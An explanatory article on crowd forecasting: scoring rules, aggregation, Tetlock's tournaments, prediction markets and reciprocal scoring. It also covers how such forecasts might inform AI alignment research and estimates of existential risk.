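# Crowd forecasting and AI alignment research: can it inform questions about existential risk?

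## What is crowd forecasting, and what has it been asked about AI?

Crowd forecasting means collecting probability estimates from many people on a defined question, combining them into a single forecast (the aggregate), and scoring the forecasters once the outcome is clear. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, largely developed its modern form. In his tournaments of the early 2010s, thousands of volunteers put probabilities on events such as a change of leader in Zimbabwe or a clash in the East China Sea. Since about 2019, researchers have tried the same method on questions that matter to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and checking that they do. These questions range from the price of computing power in a given year to whether AI will cause human extinction.

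### From question to resolution

Most of the difficulty is in the wording. Metaculus is an online forecasting platform that grew out of the work of two scientists, Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin. It gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question. Two people could watch the same events and disagree about whether a collapse had happened. Metaculus suggests asking instead what score the United States will receive in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. The question's author also writes resolution criteria, which Metaculus compares to a legal contract, and an administrator later uses them to rule on the outcome.

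Forecasters then enter a probability, or a distribution if the answer is a number or a date, and can revise it until the question closes. The platform hides the crowd's forecast at first so that early guesses don't anchor later ones. Once the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question as yes or no. The question resolves as ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, and the administrator annuls it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Neither ambiguous nor annulled questions are scored. Metaculus warns that questions about the more distant future are harder to word well.

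A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Metaculus collects these in pairs, one for the chance of B if A happens and one for the chance of B if A doesn't. Once it is clear whether A happened, the platform annuls the forecast whose condition wasn't met, so that forecast is never scored.

### Scoring

The usual yardstick in the research literature is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the example that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, work through, a forecaster who gave an event 90% scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. (Some papers add up the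 error on both outcomes, which doubles every figure and makes 2 the worst possible score.)

Squaring avoids rewarding forecasters for exaggerating. A simpler rule, giving forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened, would reward exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. A forecaster who knows that the chance of a six is about 17%, and says so, scores 0.72 on average under the simpler rule, while one who says 5% scores 0.80.

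A "proper" scoring rule gives the best expected score for stating one's true belief, and a line of algebra shows that the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes p and reports f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The reported probability f does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when f equals p. Someone who believes the probability is 80% expects a score of 0.16 if they report 80% and about 0.20 if they report 99%.

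Metaculus bases its scores on a different proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. The two rules diverge at extreme probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980 and one who gave it 0.1% gets 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Much of the disagreement about catastrophes lies in that range, and Tetlock and colleagues recommend log scoring for events with extreme tail risks.

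### Combining the forecasts

Suppose three people forecast 10%, 20% and 60%. The median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the highest forecast were 95%. The mean is 30%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability to odds (0.111, 0.25 and 1.5), multiplies them to get 0.0417, and takes the cube root, 0.347. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.347 / 1.347, or about 26%.

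Platforms combine forecasts in different ways. Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts, which replaced a median in August 2022. The choice of method matters little on ordinary questions, but on a rare event it can affect the result more than the forecasters' knowledge does. If two people put a catastrophe at 0.1% and 20%, the mean is about 10% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1.6%. Practitioners still disagree about which to prefer, so any headline probability of extinction depends partly on a statistical choice.

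Aggregate forecasts do well because individual errors partly cancel, provided the whole group doesn't err in the same direction. For questions that resolved in 2021, the plain median of Metaculus forecasts had a Brier score of 0.108. A more elaborate model that calibrated and weighted each user scored 0.107. Metaculus retired that model in November 2024.

Pushing the average forecast further from 50%, which statisticians call extremizing, has proved useful. If five people each hold a different piece of evidence for an event and each says 70%, someone who had all five pieces would probably give a higher number. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that, in a model where forecasters hold unequal amounts of information, a small push is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it, though it can still make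 a particular forecast worse.

### Platforms, markets and panels

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, where people state probabilities directly to build a public track record and occasionally win a share of a prize pool. In a prediction market, people instead trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract sells for 30 cents, a trader who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, and such purchases push the price up. Observers read the price as a probability. It combines traders' beliefs without anyone having to choose an averaging formula, though traders who stake more affect it more. Polymarket uses real money, while Manifold uses play money.

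In a paid panel, researchers choose which forecasters to recruit, so they can compare different kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), where Tetlock also works, has run several on AI. Their members include domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for a strong record on short-range questions, mostly geopolitical ones. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said the panels are meant to provide a reference set of numbers that people can dispute and track over time, like the regular surveys of economists' inflation forecasts that go back to the 1960s.

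The choice of panel can affect the answer. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere points out that Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters that includes Sempere, expected more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters FRI picked for its existential risk survey. Both groups had good short-range records.

### What Tetlock's tournaments tested

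Tetlock's first large study, published in 2005, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found that they were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had five university-based teams compete to produce the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts, and beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 60% and the rival teams by 40%. Better recruitment, a short training course and teamwork each brought a gain of roughly 10%, while the extremizing algorithm brought a gain of 35%.

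The superforecasters came from the same project. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, in teams of 12. If their success had been luck, their scores should have moved back toward the average in the second year. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that they did not. In the first week of a question, the superforecasters' average Brier score, on the 0-to-2 scale, was 0.25, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone. In the last week it was 0.07 against 0.26. Some of that gap must come from working with other top forecasters, since the elite teams were part of the treatment.

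This is strong evidence, but only about short-range forecasts. The 199 questions from the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. According to *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review by Open Philanthropy, which has funded Tetlock's research, most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. The review also reproduces an encouraging result from the project's unpublished fourth-year report: about 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance, while superforecasters were about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

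### Ten years and beyond

In *Superforecasting* (2015), written with Dan Gardner, Tetlock saw "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out", apart from the obvious and occasional lucky hits. Tetlock added that expert accuracy in the earlier study had declined toward chance by five years out. Open Philanthropy went back to the 2005 figures and found a smaller decline than that remark suggests. Its search for other long-range forecasting records mostly failed, because old predictions tend to lack stated probabilities and many are too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use at some point between 1972 and 1988, but it did not define "reliable".

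Better evidence came from questions that Tetlock posed in 1988 and 1997. Some looked 25 years ahead, so the full set could not be resolved until 2022. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups gave probabilities that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and the 1997 group also gave probabilities that particular borders would change or regions would secede. Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters' Brier scores (on the scale from 0 to 1) with those of two simple rules. One rule predicted no change every time, and the other always gave the true rate of change as its forecast, which nobody could have known in advance.

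| 25-year forecasts | All forecasters | Subject experts | Non-experts | "No change" | True rate of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders and secession | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

So people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with some accuracy, and specialists did better on nuclear weapons. But the researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and they concede that the questions were easy and the period was calm. The nuclear result rests on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in a follow-up commentary, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, that if every nuclear question had been as hard as the one on Iran, to which the experts gave an average probability of 52%, expertise would have added almost nothing.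 The original study also didn't test superforecasters. The tournament that identified them began in 2011, so none of them can have a 25-year record before 2036.

The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, the closest these data come to a question about existential catastrophe. Nuclear experts gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. It didn't happen, so the experts scored better, but they would have scored worse if it had. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that, because we can observe only one run of history, nobody can tell whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller.

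### Four kinds of question about AI

**Measurable AI progress** is the easiest to forecast in the standard way. Sempere recalls that an early Metaculus tournament included questions on the number of language-processing papers posted by January 2030, the share of software and information services in US output that year, and the performance per dollar of the best graphics chip. Such questions can resolve within months or a few years if the question writer sets a near date. They usually resolve clearly, though less clearly than they appear to. For example, "operations per dollar" depends on the numerical precision of the operations and on whether a multiplication and an addition done together count as one operation or two.

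Forecasters also use such measures as stand-ins for larger questions. The Foretell project at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, started with three scenarios for AI and US-China relations. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* describes how the project broke them into indicators, such as the level of trade and the size of Defense Department AI grants, for about 1,000 members to forecast. Forecasts of the indicators are scored, but how the indicators relate to the scenarios remains a matter of judgment.

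**Outcomes of alignment research** include whether a particular line of work will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its support for an organisation. Many of these questions could resolve in a year or two. However, "succeed" has no agreed test, and a grant renewal, though a clear event, mostly reflects the funder's opinion. One remedy is to name a judge in advance and forecast the ruling. Open Philanthropy gives the example of a Metaculus question about a disputed nuclear energy technology, which two named people were to settle, with three physicists to break a tie. Forecasting such a question partly involves predicting how the judges will assess the technology.

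**Effects of a policy or safeguard** call for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a serious AI accident by 2030 if a government requires testing before release, and the chance if it doesn't. Even if the accident is easy to define and the date is near, only the forecast whose condition comes true can be scored. The difference between the two forecasts also may not equal the policy's effect. Governments often legislate after a scare, so forecasters might reasonably expect more accidents if testing is required, even if the requirement prevents some.

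**Existential catastrophe** means human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, though studies define it differently. FRI's 2022 tournament asked separately about extinction and about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. The questions covered dates up to 2100. Deaths on that scale would be fairly easy to verify, but "disempowering humanity" is much harder to define, and Sempere thinks it stays ambiguous even when several overlapping questions address different aspects of it. A question with a 2100 deadline cannot resolve "no" before then, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

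## How could a forecast help someone working on alignment?

Eli Lifland had been forecasting on Metaculus and similar sites for more than a year when, in 2021, he asked why so few important decisions seemed to rest on crowd forecasts. He thought a forecast could inform such a decision only if someone wrote a question that bore on it, the forecast was accurate and trusted enough to act on, and the decision-makers were willing to use it. He doubted that unwillingness was the main obstacle, at least in the effective altruism movement, which funds much alignment research. Organisations there had asked for forecasts and got little they could use.

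Lifland also said that useful questions tend to resolve soon and to address disagreements that would change what somebody does if they were settled. They require judgement, since a computer can extend a trend line without a crowd, and a generalist can learn the background fairly quickly. Lifland saw the crowd mainly as a way to weigh research that specialists have already done, because volunteers won't write a full report just to enter one probability.

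### What a forecast is worth

Suppose a researcher has to choose between two research agendas. Agenda A is worth 10 if the technique it relies on works and 0 if it doesn't, while agenda B is worth 4 either way. The researcher thinks the technique has a 50% chance of working, so A has an expected value of 5 and is the better choice.

A reliable forecast that is equally likely to be 20% or 80% can change this choice. At 20%, A is worth only 2, so the researcher switches to B and gets 4. At 80%, the researcher stays with A and expects 8. Before anyone sees the forecast, the expected payoff is the average, 6, so the forecast is worth 1 more than the 5 expected without it. If the forecast is instead equally likely to be 45% or 55%, A is worth 4.5 or 5.5. Both beat B, so the researcher chooses A either way and the expected payoff stays at 5.

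If p is the forecast probability, the general formula is

value of the forecast = E[max(10p, 4)] − max(10 E[p], 4)

where E means the average over the forecasts that might come back. The two agendas are equally good at p = 40%, and a forecast adds value only if it might land below that line. Certainty about the technique would raise the expected payoff to 7, so no forecast can be worth more than 2 here.

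If B were worth 5, the researcher would start out indifferent, and even the 45%-or-55% forecast would add 0.25. Forecasts therefore help most when the options are close in expected value. An inaccurate forecast can be worse than none. If the forecast in the original example were 20% or 80% at random while the true chance was always 50%, a researcher who trusted it would abandon A half the time and average 4.5 instead of 5. A researcher who ignores a forecast, even a good one, still averages 5.

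### Choosing a research agenda

In *How To Make Prediction Markets Useful For Alignment Work* (2022), John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, listed the predictions that guide his day-to-day work. They included which recent papers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, will look correct and valuable a year or two later, whether a certain body of abstract mathematics will ever apply to real systems, and whether someone else will prove a particular conjecture if he doesn't work on it. He summarized the list as what he would later wish he had paid more attention to or dropped sooner.

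Wentworth then looked through the AI markets on Manifold. Almost all of them were about how soon AI would reach some level of ability, which hardly affects what a researcher does on a given day.

His remedy was for researchers to open markks on their own later judgement. A researcher writes down questions such as "how will I rank the importance of this agenda in three years?", promises to answer them when the time comes, and lets people trade on the answers. The researcher is the judge, so the question needs no agreed test of success. Traders profit by predicting what the researcher will think after several more years of reading and experiments. If traders give a 10% chance to an agenda that the researcher was about to join, the researcher has good reason to find out why. The researcher's later verdict may still be wrong.

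Wentworth thought the ideal person to try this was a newcomer who expected to stay in the field for a few years. A reader called tailcalled volunteered, and one of the resulting markets, *Will tailcalled think that the Natural Abstractions alignment research program has achieved something important*, was about Wentworth's own agenda, which starts from the idea that very different minds, human or artificial, will converge on the same simple concepts. Wentworth also advised asking narrower questions, such as how tractable an agenda will seem and how much later work will draw on it, and recommended markets on anything that might be valuable but would take a lot of effort to look into. Funders and mentors can use markets in a similar way. In *AI Safety Research Futarchy*, the AI safety startup Geodesic invited people to bet on proposed student projects before the final selection.

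Commenters suggested some existing markets to Wentworth, and his replies show how hard the test is to pass. He called one about a future advance in AI capabilities mildly useful, because if he expected that advance, he might assume other people would solve interpretability and so work on something else himself. He learned little from one about total spending on alignment, since he already knew roughly how easy it was to get funding. But about 18 months earlier, realising how much money was available had led him to spend more time training people. A market that helped him realise this sooner could have been valuable.

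Wentworth concluded from this that the bottleneck was asking relevant questions, and that getting good answers mattered less for the time being. Someone who worked on Manifold agreed, saying that a question conveys far more information about the world than its answer does. Staff at Manifold and Metaculus offered to help with researchers' questions, so there was probably a shortage of people who knew what to ask. The worked example partly supports Wentworth, because even an accurate forecast doesn't help if it can't change the choice. But a bad answer to a well-chosen question can do harm, and Wentworth acknowledged that the quality of answers might become the bottleneck later.

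### Preparing for fast or slow progress

One decision Lifland had in mind was whether alignment researchers should prepare more for a fast or a slow "takeoff", the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, researchers can try their methods on a series of gradually stronger systems and fix what breaks. A fast takeoff gives them few such chances, so methods they can justify in advance are more valuable.

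Takeoff speed is different from "timelines", the usual word for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. In *AGI Timelines Are Mostly Not Strategically Relevant To Alignment* (2022), written under the username johnswentworth, Wentworth says timelines matter much less to researchers than the attention they get would suggest. He estimates that implementing, testing and deploying the best alignment idea available at any given time would take about 18 months at most. If AGI is further away than that, he thinks researchers should be building up basic understanding, whether it is 10 years away or 30. Decisions about recruiting and training people have a longer horizon, but only of about five years. So a forecast that moves from 30 years to 15 may be alarming without changing anyone's plans.

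Wentworth would rather know what kind of system will get there first. Interpretability methods developed for transformers, the design behind current language models, might fail completely on a different design. A forecast of which design will come first could help a researcher decide whether to keep working on those methods.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* finds more use for timelines, partly because it covers more kinds of decision. It argues that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if AI research and development is fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Within that range, direct work has the most leverage at the shorter end and funding at the longer end. Work on making the future go well once takeover has been avoided probably has the most leverage if automation is more than 10 years away. On that view, someone deciding whether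 to do research now or save money to fund it later should care whether automation is three years away or nine. Wentworth's own thresholds of five years and 18 months also imply that timeline forecasts become more useful as AGI gets closer, because the forecasts can then fall on either side of a threshold.

### Deciding when a safeguard must be ready

Developers of advanced AI have a more definite use for forecast dates. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, companies that sign up define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards they would need at each one. They also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability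 distribution, and must state their assumptions and uncertainties. They may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and estimates produced with other developers. According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a taskforce of signatories has discussed combining the companies' estimates into a single view for the industry.

For deciding when to start a security upgrade, the early end of a forecast distribution matters much more than its middle. Suppose the upgrade takes 12 months to build, and the aggregate forecast gives a 5% chance that the company will reach the next tier within 12 months, a 30% chance within 18 months and a 60% chance within 24. If work starts today, there is a 5% chance that the model arrives before the upgrade, but if work starts in six months, the chance is 30%. A manager who looked only at the median,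 which falls between 18 and 24 months, might think there was half a year to spare.

Unlike most users of forecasts, the company can also hold the model back if the safeguard is late. The forecast is still useful, because delay costs money and a company under competitive pressure may be reluctant to wait.

### Early warning

The evidence from Tetlock's tournaments is strongest for forecasts that look weeks or months ahead, so even someone who doubts that people can forecast decades ahead can make a case for short-range forecasts. Linch Zhang's *Early-warning Forecasting Center* (2022) proposed an organisation that would privately track the chance of a catastrophe in the next month or year. If the aggregate forecast rose above a threshold set in advance, the centre would alert a few trusted decision-makers, such as major funders, and keep updating its numbers. Zhang hoped that this would allow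 several weeks to redirect people and money.

Zhang compared the centre to a hedge fund, which turns large amounts of messy information into prices. The centre would eventually have between 50 and 1,000 staff, many of them collecting data or writing questions. Some forecasters would review every question every 3 to 12 months. Others would watch for signals, such as an unusual number of pneumonia cases in one city, and pass them to a team that tried to update the main forecasts within a day. Zhang preferred a firm to a prediction market because he expected forecasters in large markets to duplicate and waste a lot of effort, and because some forecasts might involve dangerous information that the centre should not publish.

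The plan is clearest for pandemics. Zhang's tentative trigger was a disease that is always fatal, has no known cure, spreads from each case to more than four people and has already infected more than 1,000. He admitted that AI was harder because nobody yet knew which signs would mark a turning point. He suggested building the forecasting team while researchers worked out those signs, which he thought they might do within ten years.

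A commenter asked what useful actions the extra weeks would make possible and how valuable those actions would be. Zhang conceded that the whole argument rested on one hypothetical case. The commenter was right to ask, since a warning is useless if nobody has an action ready. Zhang noted that many effective altruists saw early that COVID-19 was serious, yet few did much to slow it.

Sentinel, described in *Sentinel* (2025) by Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, already does a small version of this. It publishes a weekly brief on global risks with five part-time forecasters and a budget of about $300,000 a year. Its forecasters were originally meant to alert an emergency response team whenever they judged a risk high enough. But in 2025 the organisation cut back its emergency response work for lack of money, even though Sur and Sempere think much of its impact depends on what people do with a warning.

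### Does forecasting take effort from solving the problem?

In late 2022 the philanthropic Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for work that substantially changed its probabilities for three claims about AI. Two were about when AGI would arrive. The third was that, if AGI arrived by 2070, losing control of it would lead to human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future. Emrik (2022), in *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, worried that the prize would draw people away from solving the problem. He pointed out that someone could predict everything about AGI perfectly without making it any more likely to be safe.

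Emrik argued that alignment is a young field with no settled authority on what to work on, so it depends on researchers following their own judgement, and a large prize for one kind of task interferes with that. Emrik also argued that the choice between research strategies may depend mostly on whether they are technically plausible, which researchers learn more about by trying them than by refining a forecast date. Finally, Emrik expected forecasting to reach diminishing returns sooner, because weighing existing arguments is easier than coming up with new ones.

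Misha Yagudin replied that the information could be very valuable to the Future Fund in particular, which might move almost all its money to AI if it became convinced that the danger was very high. Sempere objected to treating forecasting as separate from useful work, since he uses probabilities to weed out bad models of the world. He said forecasts of nuclear risk had affected some decisions. He agreed that direct work is more important if AI is already the top priority, but somebody still has to find out whether it is, and forecasting is one way to do that.

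Emrik conceded that the details of a particular decision would probably outweigh these general arguments. But he still held that if someone's estimates already favour direct work, and no evidence they are likely to get would change that, more forecasting is wasted effort. This is the same logic as the 45%-or-55% forecast, and it explains why both sides could be right. An alignment researcher with a settled agenda may gain nothing from a new extinction estimate, while a fund could redirect its entire budget because of it.

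The objection is also weaker when one forecast serves many people. If 20 researchers are choosing between agendas A and B, a forecast that is equally useful to each of them is 20 times as useful as it would be to one, and it only has to be produced once. The forecasters don't have to be alignment researchers, either. One commenter on Wentworth's proposal argued that many people who want to help are better suited to forecasting than to technical work. Writing the questions is harder to delegate, because it takes someone who knows the field well enough to see which answers would change what people do.

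## How can forecasters be rewarded for accuracy about human extinction?

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if forecasters expect to be rewarded according to their score whatever the outcome. Nobody can promise that for questions about extinction. Such a promise is possible for lesser catastrophes, but the usual scoring rules give forecasters little reason to estimate small probabilities carefully.

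### Scores that arrive only if humanity survives

A manager asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter, and promises to pay for an accurate answer when the quarter ends. If the firm goes bankrupt, it can't pay, so the employee's best answer is 0% whatever the real risk. Lehmann (2024) gives this example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to reward answers that nobody can check, and sees the same problem in forecasts of global catastrophe.

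Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of extinction is p, reports f, and cares about the Brier score only if people are still around to see it. The expected penalty is

(1 − p)f²

which is smallest when f is zero. Someone who believes 10% expects a penalty of 0.009 for saying so and no penalty for saying 0%.

As Lehmann points out, a proper scoring rule still works if the organiser checks only some of the answers. For example, psychologists who forecast whether ten studies will replicate should answer honestly about all ten, as long as each study has some chance of being repeated. But the chance of receiving a score has to be the same whether or not the event happens. Forecasts about extinction fail this condition because the chance of receiving a score is zero if extinction happens.

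Prediction markets also reward accuracy about extinction poorly. A contract that pays $1 on extinction pays when nobody can collect, so even a trader who puts the risk at 10% has no reason to buy it except to resell it. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if humanity survives 2100, can pay living winners, but only after a long wait. If the extinction contract cost 10 cents, a trader who thought the real risk was close to zero could buy the survival contract for 90 cents and earn about 0.14% a year until 2100, which would attract few people. The price could therefore stay too low or too high for decades, and interest rates might affect it more than anybody's view of the risk.

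Rewards can also distort forecasts of good outcomes. Sempere notes that if AI makes everyone unimaginably rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth very little, so forecasters have a reason to bet against it.

### Small probabilities and quiet years

Survivors of a catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population could still score forecasts of it. But under the Brier score, the expected penalty for misreporting is the squared gap between report and belief, which is tiny when both are small probabilities. Someone who believes 3% and reports 0.4% loses 0.0007 on average, despite understating the risk by a factor of more than seven. Someone who believes 50% and reports 60% loses 0.01, about 15 times as much.

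The log score corrects this. Under that rule, reporting 0.4% instead of 3% worsens the average score by 0.035, and reporting 60% instead of 50% worsens it by 0.020. However, a forecaster who reports 0.4% scores worse than one who reports 3% only in the 3% of cases where the catastrophe happens, and scores better in the other 97% under either rule.

A forecaster who always predicts "no change" can look skilled when an event is rare. An event with a 2% chance each year has an 82% chance of not happening for ten years in a row (0.98¹⁰ = 0.82). If it doesn't happen in those years, a forecaster who says 0% has a perfect record, and one who correctly says 2% has a slightly worse one. Sempere, who uses the example of a 2% risk of a pandemic, says that such an event takes 50 years on average to arrive. If it arrives in exactly the fiftieth year, the forecaster who always said 0% has a total Brier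 penalty of 1, and the one who always said 2% has a penalty of 0.98, so fifty years of accurate forecasts earn an advantage of only 0.02. If the event is extinction, nobody is left to score the forecasts, so the accurate forecaster never gets even that small advantage.

People may respond to scores on rare events more than this arithmetic suggests. Lehmann cites a 2025 study by Atanasov and colleagues in which Brier scoring improved forecasts of low-probability events compared with no scoring. Most participants presumably tried to be accurate without working out how little accuracy would earn them.

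### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Suppose the risk of a disaster is 20% if governments do nothing and 2% if they act, and they act whenever the published forecast is above 10%. No published forecast can then be accurate. If it is above 10%, governments act and the true risk falls to 2%. If it is 10% or lower, they do nothing and the true risk is 20%.

Sempere calls this a fixed-point problem. If governments' response instead grew gradually with the forecast, some number in between would be accurate. But that number would describe the risk that remains after governments respond, and a minister who mistook it for the risk of doing nothing might decide that no response was needed. Forecasters could estimate the chance of disaster if nobody acts, which is the number the minister needs, but like any conditional forecast, it can't be scored if somebody does act.

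### The extinction questions on Metaculus

Metaculus has asked about extinction for years, and some of the results are hard to reconcile. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several. The forecast on the most active question was a 0.3% chance of extinction before 2100. The community's forecasts on a set of linked questions, the Ragnarök series, implied a 12.16% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% by 2100, while the weighted model that Metaculus later retired implied 3.66%. Forecasts on another question put the existential risk from AGI at between 9.3% and 50%, depending on when AGI arrives.

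Some of these numbers are more compatible than they look. A population fall of just over 95% would leave almost 400 million people alive, so 0.3% and 12.16% could both be right if only one such collapse in 40 ended in extinction. But at one point Metaculus users gave extinction by 2100 a 2% chance and the death of more than 95% of humanity only a 1% chance. Those two forecasts can't both be right, because extinction would include the death of more than 95% of humanity.

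Linch Zhang, then one of Metaculus' most active users, gave reasons for distrusting the figures. Zhang said that forecasters had no incentive to do well on these questions and got terrible feedback. Some had talked, Zhang hoped jokingly, about betting low because they wouldn't get a score if everyone was dead. Some of the questions also drew few people. The page for one in the *Ragnarök Question Series*, about whether a global catastrophe would come from "other risks", showed 30 forecasters.

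The forecasters may have been sincere, since many people answer honestly without a reward, but we can't tell from the scores which of them did. The weighted model's estimate was less than a third of the community's. Perhaps forecasters with better records saw less danger, or perhaps the habits that lead to a good record on short-term questions also lead people to understate rare disasters.

### Reciprocal scoring

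When there is no outcome to score against, an organiser can score forecasters against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recommend recruiting people with strong forecasting records and dividing them into teams that don't communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. The organiser can pay them within days, even if the question is about 2100.

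Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many will die in pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. A lazy answer is 0, a quick search suggests 100 million, and serious modelling suggests 500 million. Any of these wins if everybody picks it, so the prize alone gives nobody a reason to do the modelling. But if everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does the modelling, the other two have to do it too to match her. *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural meeting point for teams that expect each other to aim for accuracy.

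The argument requires everyone to believe that careful work leads to the same answer. That belief is plausible for next month's oil price, but people who have thought hard about extinction from AI still disagree widely.

Private knowledge is another difficulty. Lehmann describes a game in which two players earn points for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx will write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding some piece of evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 0.1% chance, that figure rises to 95%. Anyone who finds the evidence still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median.

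In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants, who answered ten questions about things like the oil price, the weather in New York and COVID-19 cases in India on 30 June. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the real outcomes, and another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters. In a control group, the researchers drew the winners at random. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations, measured from the control group's mean, so a more negative number means better accuracy.

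| Group | Best guesses only | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly beat random prizes. It did as well as ordinary scoring on people's best guesses and slightly worse on the full range. Lehmann objects that this wasn't quite the method Karger and colleagues had proposed, because participants were predicting a panel they had good reason to think was more accurate than they were, rather than a group of equals who were trying to predict them in return. The panel's own prizes also depended on the real outcomes. The experiment shows that people will work to match a good proxy for the truth, but it doesn't show what two teams would do if neither team's prizes depended on real outcomes.

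A second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen strong forecasters. In August 2020 they forecast US deaths from COVID-19 as things stood and under each of 13 policies. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

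The purpose was to compare policies, which the teams could have done well even with the wrong totals. The 2020 figure was also still close to the 75th percentile of their forecasts. But when everyone makes the same mistake, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for sharing it. A forecaster who had correctly expected 379,000 deaths would have been about 100,000 away from a typical colleague and would have lost money for it. The agreement between the teams did not reveal the error. Seven of the 19 people who answered a survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, although the average difference was only 15%.

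Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures such as reciprocal scoring a silver standard and real outcomes the gold standard. They would trust reciprocal scoring only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict things that can be checked. For long-range questions, they suggest asking forecasters for both their own probability and a prediction of the other team's median, so that dissenters can record their own view without losing the quick reward for predicting the median. FRI later used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 tournament. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the people who best predicted others' views in that tournament also gave lower risks of extinction.

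Related methods have a mixed record. Lehmann describes a 2014 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which online workers repeatedly earned money for reports that matched in certain ways. They soon settled on false reports that paid better, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. However, the game was unusually easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort. In a different experiment, people had to do extra tasks to get information. Those who bet on each other's answers did more tasks than people on a flat fee, but fewer than people who bet on the real result. Lehmann concludes that the evidence for these methods is too sparse and weak to recommend using them yet. The best-supported finding is that people answer more honestly if researchers just tell them that honesty pays, although that claim isn't always true.

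### Self-resolving markets

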